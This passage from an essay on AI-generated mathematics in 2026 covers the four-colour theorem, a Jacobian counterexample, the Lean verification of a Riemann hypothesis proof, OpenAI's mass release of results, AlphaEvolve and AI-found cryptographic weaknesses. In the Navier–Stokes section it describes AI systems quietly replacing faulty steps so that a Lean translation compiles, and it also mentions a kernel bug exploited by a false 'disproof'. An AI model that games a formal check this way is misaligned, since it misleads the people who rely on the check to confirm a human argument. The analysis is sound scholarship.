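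Mathematicians also had practical doubts, as much about the hand-written part of the proof as about the computer part. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check it, gave up, and found it easier to write their own proof along the same lines. Their version, published in 1997, needed 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving scores, compared with the hundreds of rules Appel and Haken had used. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, covering both the computer calculation and the reasoning around it.

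Nobody has found a short explanation of why four colours are enough, but people learned other things from the work. Moving scores around a network is now a standard method in graph theory, the study of networks. The 1997 proof led to a faster procedure for colouring a map, and techniques Gonthier developed for the formal proof later helped his team formalise a much longer theorem about groups. Most of this came from people who reworked the proof. The theorem itself was also useful, since Robertson, Seymour and Thomas relied on it in 1993 to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a broader claim about colouring networks.

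### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Subtracting x² from the second number undoes the map.

The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this number is non-zero at exactly the points near which the map can be undone. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

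In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. A post by the mathematician John Baez, Baez (2026), gives the map, which takes (x, y, z) to the three numbers:

A = y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³

B = 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y

C = 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map takes (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo it. Checking this takes a few minutes. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 are both −1/2, so:

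A = 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4

B = −27/8 + 39/8 − 3/2 = 0

C = 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the example in the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July.

Tao pointed out that the example is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be unlikely to find it. Verifying it doesn't explain where the formulas come from. Tao uses the word "digestion" for turning a correct proof into an explanation that people can follow and reuse. This example is small enough to digest with school algebra.

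Let s = x/(xy + 1). Substituting the formulas for A, B and C shows that s always satisfies a cubic equation:

2As³ − Bs² + 2s − C = 0

Undoing the map therefore means solving a cubic, which can have three solutions. Write D = 3As² − Bs + 1, which is half the slope of the cubic at s. Each solution with D not equal to 0 gives back one point:

x = s/D

y = B − 3As

z = AD³ − y²(3D + D²)

When A = −1/4 and B = C = 0, the cubic is −s³/2 + 2s = 0. Its solutions, 0, 2 and −2, give the three points above.

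The cubic also explains why the determinant is constant. Two solutions can merge only where D = 0, and there x would be infinite, so no point corresponds to a merged solution. Every other solution changes smoothly as A, B and C change, so the map can be undone near every point. (Where xy + 1 = 0, s is infinite, but the same argument works with 1/s.) The determinant is therefore a polynomial that is never 0, and over the complex numbers such a polynomial must be constant. Near the origin the map is roughly (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2, so the determinant is −2 everywhere.

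A reader who has followed this knows that the conjecture is false and also how a map can be reversible near every point and still send three different points to the same point. They could then look for other equations that behave like this cubic.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the error in the estimate is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for x of at least 2,657. There are about 24.7 quadrillion primes below 10¹⁸, and the error would be less than 1.65 billion, or about one part in 15 million.

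The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a guide to judging such releases, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard asks whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, whether Lean can process all the code without errors, whether the result is really a proof of that statement, and whether it depends on a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*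 (2026), the day after Alpöge's release.

Matching the statement was fairly easy, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if zeta is 0 at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because zeta is infinite there, but Mathlib still assigns it a value, since Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

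Other theorems are much harder to state. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

To compile the code, Lean has to process every file, which takes a powerful computer for a library this size. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof compiled without errors on the day of release. Dozens of other people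 then compiled it and got an identical copy of the finished proof.

The library could still have redefined something, so that "Riemann hypothesis" meant something else by the end. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

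A bug in the kernel was a real concern, because in July 2026 Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean had accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof exploited an error in the kernel. It also passed an out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated error there. The developers fixed Lean's error an hour after receiving the report.

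Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by building con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent and does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore made a second version in Rust, because the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to share the same bug. He adds in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

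Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and nanoda took about 28 minutes. Lean's own kernel accepted every file separately. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a slower run of that kernel over the whole exported proof was still going on the morning of 22 November, but by then several other kernels had accepted the same export. The communities had already declared "full confidence" in the proof, with good reason, since an error would have to get past several programs that different people wrote in different languages.

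Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims about wider families, which this proof does not cover.

### What people have extracted from the Riemann proof

Published figures for the length of the proof differ because they refer to different documents. The Lean code has about 17 million lines. Alpöge also had Claude draft a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish. At 100 pages a day, it would take nearly seven years to read. He published a four-page note alongside the code. The 940-page figure refers to a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked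 in Lean* that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's proof on the same day, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

Much of the 250,000 pages is probably padding. Alpöge joked that the first theorem began by observing that a number not equal to 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He expects much shorter arguments to follow.

His note does outline an idea. It starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1969 for a version of the Riemann hypothesis about curves over finite fields. In that setting, the hypothesis comes down to counting the points on a curve. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is 0 many times over at each of these points, as (x − 1)³ is 0 three times over at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is 0 ten times over at each point, there are at most 100 points.

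Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the substitute, a long chain of theta lifts, which convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The length of the chain grows with the square root of the range of primes under study.

So specialists know what the proof resembles and what its main new ingredient is, but that is not nearly enough to reconstruct it. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth with an automatic map of the Lean code. On this map, the steps fall into 12 fields of mathematics, and 29% of the links between steps join different fields. Both figures are higher than for the four other proofs Zador mapped, including Fermat's Last Theorem.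 The figures are rough, because Zador sorted the steps largely by the names of files and results.

Maier wrote in late November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Specialists have started to present it to their colleagues. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on it in Cambridge, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre. They had come to hear the proof explained, since few of them can have doubted by then that the theorem was true.

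### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Publishing a written proof with the Lean code might solve the problem, because people could read the proof while computers checked the code. OpenAI released both in September 2026 for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when a smooth outside force pushes it.

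Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof establishes the theorem but does not show that the paper's own proof is correct. They start with a simple example, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). As with the faulty version of Euclid's proof, the valid formal proof did not make the original argument sound.

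If an AI system's task is to produce Lean code that compiles, it has a strong incentive to replace bad steps in the proof it is translating. It revises its code until Lean accepts it, and replacing a bad step works just as well as translating a good one.

In OpenAI's case, Bastounis and colleagues found that Lemma 8.6 differs between the paper and the Lean version. The lemma is about recovering a function from its rate of change in one direction. To control m derivatives of the function, the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of the rate of change, while the Lean version requires m + 5.

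The difference comes from how each version shows that a sum is finite. Both break the function into waves, one for each point k on a flat grid. To recover the function, they divide each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/|k|, where |k| is the distance from the centre of the grid, and this uses up one derivative. The contributions of all the waves must then add up to something finite. The paper uses three more derivatives for this, because the sum of 1/|k|³ over the grid is finite. The Lean proof uses an existing result with 1/|k|⁴, which takes four.

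They also found a bound on the fluid's pressure that the Lean proof derives by a different argument, giving a different formula.

Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. The extra derivative probably doesn't affect the main theorem, because the functions there are smooth, meaning they have as many derivatives as needed. But anyone who wanted to use Lemma 8.6 on a function with only m + 4 derivatives would have to check the paper's argument, because the Lean proof doesn't cover that case.

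Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare a particular paper with its formal version line by line, as the researchers did, but this is slow. Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoids the problem for now because it has no written version to compare with the code. Anyone who writes one will have to show that it matches the code or have referees check it separately.

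### Whether an unreadable certificate is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that OpenAI has supplied an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but has not really solved it. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026) separates two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and build on. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a genuine proof has to be both, and that AI can now produce logical proofs with no intelligible counterpart.

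They acknowledge the value of formal proof, saying that the Lean version "secures certainty" and that an intelligible argument with gaps can also hold a field back. Their case is strongest for the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says it wants proofs for the understanding they give as well as the certainty.

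In a later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. This part of their argument is weaker. Sutherland's page gives instructions for checking the Riemann proof in a few minutes on a computer with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Someone who follows them is trusting machines, as Tymoczko said of the four-colour theorem, but is not relying on any mathematician's word.

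The main reply is that the certificate settles the question, which is very valuable. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that all of these results are now confirmed. One example is Schoenfeld's bound on the error in counting primes, which people can use without understanding Alpöge's proof. Lean users can also build on the theorem directly. Within two days, volunteers had combined it with existing code to prove Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be.

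In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, assuming a form of the Riemann hypothesis, that for infinitely many primes p, 1/p has the longest possible repeating block of decimals, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does. His result still depends on that assumption, because it concerns a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof covers. If people understood Alpöge's proof, they could better judge whether it extends to that family.

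Much of this disagreement is about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede accept that the theorem is certain, and Yates doesn't claim that anyone has understood it. It would be odd to still call the Riemann hypothesis open if people could safely rely on it, as a strict reading of De Toffoli and Duede's definition suggests we should. But they are right that people wanted a proof for more reasons than to learn whether the hypothesis is true.

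### Tao's ordering

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and his collaborators also announced two results about fluids. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed all three in order of how well people had digested them:

1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy use of AI, that a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, with no outside force. They wrote a proof that people can read, and also formalised it in Lean.
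2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Tao considers their paper readable in a technical sense, and the strategy is clear. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that keeps the same shape as it shrinks, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had expected that this route might work. The proof still needs a proper write-up.
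3. The generalised Riemann hypothesis had only a Lean proof.

All three had formal proofs, so checking them in Lean could not have distinguished between them. Tao's ranking depends on how much work remains before other mathematicians can use the ideas, which can change. The Jacobian counterexample began as a bare formula and had an explanation within days, while the four-colour theorem still has no short explanation after 50 years.

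Tao has also worried that digestion may not happen at all. In a post from early September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could appear in a way that "contaminates" the problem as a source of further advances. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests how that might happen, since students left the subject once they thought he had answered its main questions. Tao expects the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but sees one advantage in having a human author whom mathematicians can question.

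## What AI-generated mathematics has been used for

By early December 2026, most AI-generated results had neither found practical use nor helped people prove other theorems, as far as public reports show. Mathematicians had built on a few of the famous ones, in one case within a day. Outside mathematics, the clearest effects were on Google's data centres and on the cryptography that protects the internet.

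### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of papers that an internal model had produced, in fields from number theory to mathematical physics. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, took stock of the release:

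| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems the model attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372, or 9% of those attempted |
| Problems fully solved, by OpenAI's classification | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Problems solved in special cases | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 of the 372 |
| Papers | 722 |
| Papers withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
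| Papers that needed repairs by 10 October | 14 |
| Share with a complete Lean proof | 42% |

The totals come from the online repository that holds the papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) has the same figures for papers, problems and attempts. OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't include the totals, but it confirms that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot, and that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

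The 42% seems to be a share of papers, not problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports 300 Lean proofs among the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error. There are almost two papers for each problem, so the share of problems with a Lean proof could be higher or lower.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result costs $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If each failure cost as much as a success, 4,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each published result. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but it excludes the work of reading the papers, which falls on other people. On 7 October the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. OpenAI came to describe such manuscripts as "a form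 of raw research data". For its next large announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to work through the results.

OpenAI said in September, in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that new mathematics "may result in a wide range of applications". Two months is too short to test that, since even the papers that patents cite directly came out about six years before the patents, on average.

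### The zero-free strip

The most celebrated result in the release concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that every non-trivial zero lies in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, but they could rule out only a sliver along each edge, which narrows with distance from the real axis. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The non-trivial zeros are symmetric about real part 1/2, so none can have a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out a quarter of the strip.

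Leech and colleagues rated the significance of this result as "unprecedented if true", because it would remove an unproved assumption about the zeros from many theorems. They rated its practicality as "none". The strip implies that the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁸ that is 5.6 quadrillion, nearly a quarter of the number of primes below x, so the bound is weak until x is much larger.

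Leech and colleagues answer "none" because the theorem turns some algorithms that rely on chance into ones that don't, and the versions that rely on chance are already fast. For example, the Miller–Rabin test is used to find primes for RSA keys. It picks a number at random and does a short calculation that either proves the candidate is not prime or lets it through. A candidate that is not prime gets through at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it gets through 40 rounds is below one in 10²⁴.

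If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a program can instead prove that n is prime by running the test with every number up to 2(ln n)². For the 1,024-bit primes in a typical RSA key, this takes about a million rounds rather than 40. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers the functions that this method depends on. However, few people would do 25,000 times as much computing to remove such a small risk.

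### Using a theorem and using its proof

Other mathematicians used the strip immediately. Four other papers in the same release cite it, and at least two follow-ups appeared within four days. They used it in completely different ways.

Cetin Hakimoglu-Brown's *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses only the statement of OpenAI's result, that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The constant Λ is 0 or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the best proven upper limit was 0.2. The argument uses the result once, to show that a certain quantity starts at no more than (2 × 7/8 − 1)², or 9/16. An old theorem would turn that into a limit of 9/32, about 0.28, which is worse than 0.2, but Hakimoglu-Brown's own comparison lowers it to 0.13963. In the draft, which is dated the day after the release, Hakimoglu-Brown acknowledges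 having examined neither OpenAI's proof nor the Lean version.

Baiying Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, needed the proof. The argument contains a quantity ℓ, which measures the size of a set of primes that it builds in, and the edge of the strip is at:

11/12 − ℓ/4

The original choice of ℓ = 1/6 puts the edge at 7/8, or 0.875. Liu found that the error terms left enough room to raise ℓ by 1/10,000, which moves the edge to 0.874975. Adjusting two other quantities as well moves it to about 0.874957. The gain is tiny, but Liu also proved that no other choice of these quantities can do better without new estimates, which nobody could learn from the theorem alone. Liu used OpenAI's Codex to help search for improvements and Anthropic's Claude to help check them, and produced a Lean proof.

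Later papers developed the method further. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the edge again, though it stays above 0.87. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) uses a different number system to prove that a strip exists.

The November proof made much of this obsolete. Mathematicians had already shown that Λ cannot be below 0, so it is now known to be exactly 0, and the proof superseded Hakimoglu-Brown's limit after about six weeks. Liu's theorem has kept more of its value because it also applies to a wider family of functions that the November proof does not cover.

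The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Many results follow from the conjecture's statement alone, so people can use them without knowing the proof. One concerns splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For any network, an algorithm from the 1990s achieves, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Researchers had shown that if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts doubt that P = NP. Now that the conjecture has been proved, this limit depends only on P and NP being different.

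Extending the proof is much harder. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the paper was "impossible to read" without help from AI. She also found that it relies on a strange new kind of error-correcting code. This matters because later users of mathematics have mostly borrowed its concepts. In August the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI results were either counterexamples or known techniques applied in new places, and that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework. Only about a fifth of the October results are counterexamples. The code may be a new concept, although it will be hard to tell until somebody uses it for something else.

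Some results are useful mainly for closing off a line of enquiry. In November, AI proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups for problems with random inputs, so researchers can stop looking for them. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that most experts already doubted these speed-ups existed, and that the proof does not change how anyone builds a quantum computer.

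Other results prove that something exists but don't provide it. One October paper proves that a quantum computer could carry out any operation on its data efficiently if it had access to the right table of answers. It gives no efficient way to make the table, so nobody can use the theorem in practice yet.

### Three faster algorithms

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm can therefore be faster in theory but slower on every input anyone will ever have. The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan called such algorithms "galactic".

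The October release contains an extreme example, a new method for multiplying two n-digit numbers. The best previous method took about n × log n steps. The new one takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, though Aaronson warns that he may have miscounted the 9s. For numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, the saving is less than one part in a trillion, before allowing for any extra work the new method needs. It is still a real discovery, because many people had believed that n log n was the limit.

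The 3-SAT problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the best earlier methods took about 1.307^n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time must always grow at least as fast as c^n for some fixed c above 1. On 26 October OpenAI announced that this is false, and Anthropic has posted its own refutation. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, which means the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

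This guarantees nothing about a problem of any particular size. For example, if a new algorithm took 2^(10n/log₂ n) steps, it would beat 1.307^n only for problems with more than about 62 million variables, at which size both methods would need around 2^(24 million) steps. Engineers who check chip designs already solve many problems of this type with millions of variables, because real problems have patterns that their programs exploit.

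The refutation has had a bigger effect on theory. Hundreds of theorems state that some problem has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, is true. For example, biologists compare two stretches of DNA by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other. The standard method takes about n² steps for sequences of length n, and in 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a substantially faster one would refute the stronger hypothesis. That was a good reason not to look for a faster method, and the refutation has removed it. Knowing that the hypothesis is false is enough to see this, but anyone who hopes to use the refutation to write a better program has to understand the proof. That is easier now that there are simpler proofs, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in October that researchers had posted within days.

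**Linear programming.** A bakery that wants the most profitable mix of loaves and cakes, given limited flour and oven time, has a linear program with two variables. Airlines and oil refineries solve versions with many thousands of variables. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. But the number of steps depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem had. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. On 24 November OpenAI released one, which settled what the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in her field.

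Commercial programs mostly store every number to about 16 digits, so the number of digits rarely grows in practice, and a guarantee against that growth may not make them faster. Among earlier methods with a polynomial-time guarantee, Khachiyan's was much slower in practice than the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 and which has no such guarantee. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method was fast, and commercial programs still use its descendants. Somebody will have to write a good implementation of the new algorithm to find out whether it is fast in practice.

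The other problem Huiberts names is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in the same release. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. The disproof shows that on some shapes even the shortest path is too long, so no version of the method that keeps to the edges can have a guarantee like Khachiyan's. Knowing this result is enough for researchers to stop looking for such a version.

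**Minimum spanning trees.** A minimum spanning tree connects a set of places at the lowest total cost, for example when laying cable between villages. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the number of possible links. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, called this "a huge open problem for decades". A method that makes random choices had achieved proportional time in the 1990s. The best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it does not exceed 4 for any network that could physically exist. The new algorithm can therefore improve on the old guarantee by a factor of 4 at most, and its overheads could easily cancel that gain.

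In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that is as fast as any method based on comparing costs, up to a constant factor, although nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, which is how researchers usually pose the problem, then the 2002 method has always run in time proportional to the size of the input, and programmers could rely on the new guarantee while still using code written for the 2002 method.

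Khanna and colleagues say that the main ideas came entirely from the model GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it, so in this case they had to follow the argument before publishing the result.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

The best-documented practical gains come from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which mostly did not prove theorems. The system, which the company described in a 2025 paper of the same name, improves computer programs in repeated rounds. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It works only on problems where a computer can calculate the score.

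AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of either memory or processors wastes whatever it has left of the other. For each machine, the rule calculates what fraction of the free processors and what fraction of the free memory the job would use. It adds the two fractions and the ratio of each to the other, and ranks the machine with the lowest total first.

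Take a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free, it would use half of each, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free, it would use half the processors and a quarter of the memory, for 0.5 + 0.25 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.25. The rule picks the first machine, which has the lower total, because the second would be left with plenty of memory and few processors to use it. DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's fleet. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it, predict what it would do and fix it.

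AlphaEvolve also made a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the total. AlphaEvolve sped up a widely used routine in language models by up to 32.5%, and simplified a circuit that Google planned to use in its AI chips.

The same paper also contains a result in pure mathematics. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices using 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the new method would use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This result attracted much of the attention, but Google's reported savings came from the paper's other results.

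AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that AI can produce useful algorithms, but weak evidence about the usefulness of AI-generated proofs. Engineers tested the scheduling rule and it worked, but nobody proved that it is the best possible. The gains came quickly because AlphaEvolve worked on problems Google already had, whereas the October problems came from mathematicians' lists.

### Cryptography and harmful use

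A large quantum computer could break RSA by factoring its keys quickly. Most of the intended replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find the grid point nearest to a given location when the grid is described awkwardly.

The problem already appears in two dimensions. The points with whole-number coordinates form a grid, and every point in it is a combination of the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1). The longer steps (7, 4) and (5, 3) produce the same grid. With the short steps, rounding (3.1, 1.9) gives the nearest grid point, (3, 2). With the long steps, (3.1, 1.9) is −0.2 of the first plus 0.9 of the second, and rounding these to 0 and 1 gives the wrong point, (5, 3). This mistake is easy to fix in two dimensions, but no known method fixes it quickly in hundreds of dimensions.

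AI-generated mathematics has both supported and threatened these systems. One of ten results that OpenAI announced in August shows that finding even a roughly nearest point is hard in the worst case, according to the company's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This offers general reassurance, but it does not prove that any particular system is secure, because practical systems rely on easier versions of the problem.

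On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of certain systems. The fourth describes a new attack, which would need a quantum computer and applies to some lattices with extra structure. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for agreeing secret keys and for digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the standards, said it remained confident in them.

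Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new US standards were unaffected. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

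The result is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it. However, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the usual size. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still fell sharply.

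This is probably the fastest practical effect that any AI-generated mathematics has had, and it consists of damage and the cost of avoiding it. A method for breaking a code is useful first of all to anyone who wants to read other people's messages or forge their signatures, though people who cite the usefulness of pure mathematics tend to count every use as a benefit. Thieves and spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them when they have a method, so switching to new standards later does not protect messages already sent. Defenders also have to replace every outdated system, because an attacker needs to find only one.

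The same discovery can protect people if defenders hear of it first. A code's weaknesses exist whether or not anyone has found them, and a company that warns governments about one gives defenders a head start over an adversary who would have kept it secret. Keeping the method secret extends that head start, but it also prevents most cryptographers from learning what to avoid in future designs.

How much of the mathematics people need depends on their role. Anthropic and OpenAI expect organisations to change their encryption because of an announcement that does not include the theorem. An attacker needs the method but not a proof that it works, because successfully decrypting a message shows that it does. The cryptographers who judged the lattice attack had the hardest task, because they had to understand how it works to say that the attack leaves the standards intact but will probably improve.

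## Whether the argument from later usefulness covers AI-generated mathematics

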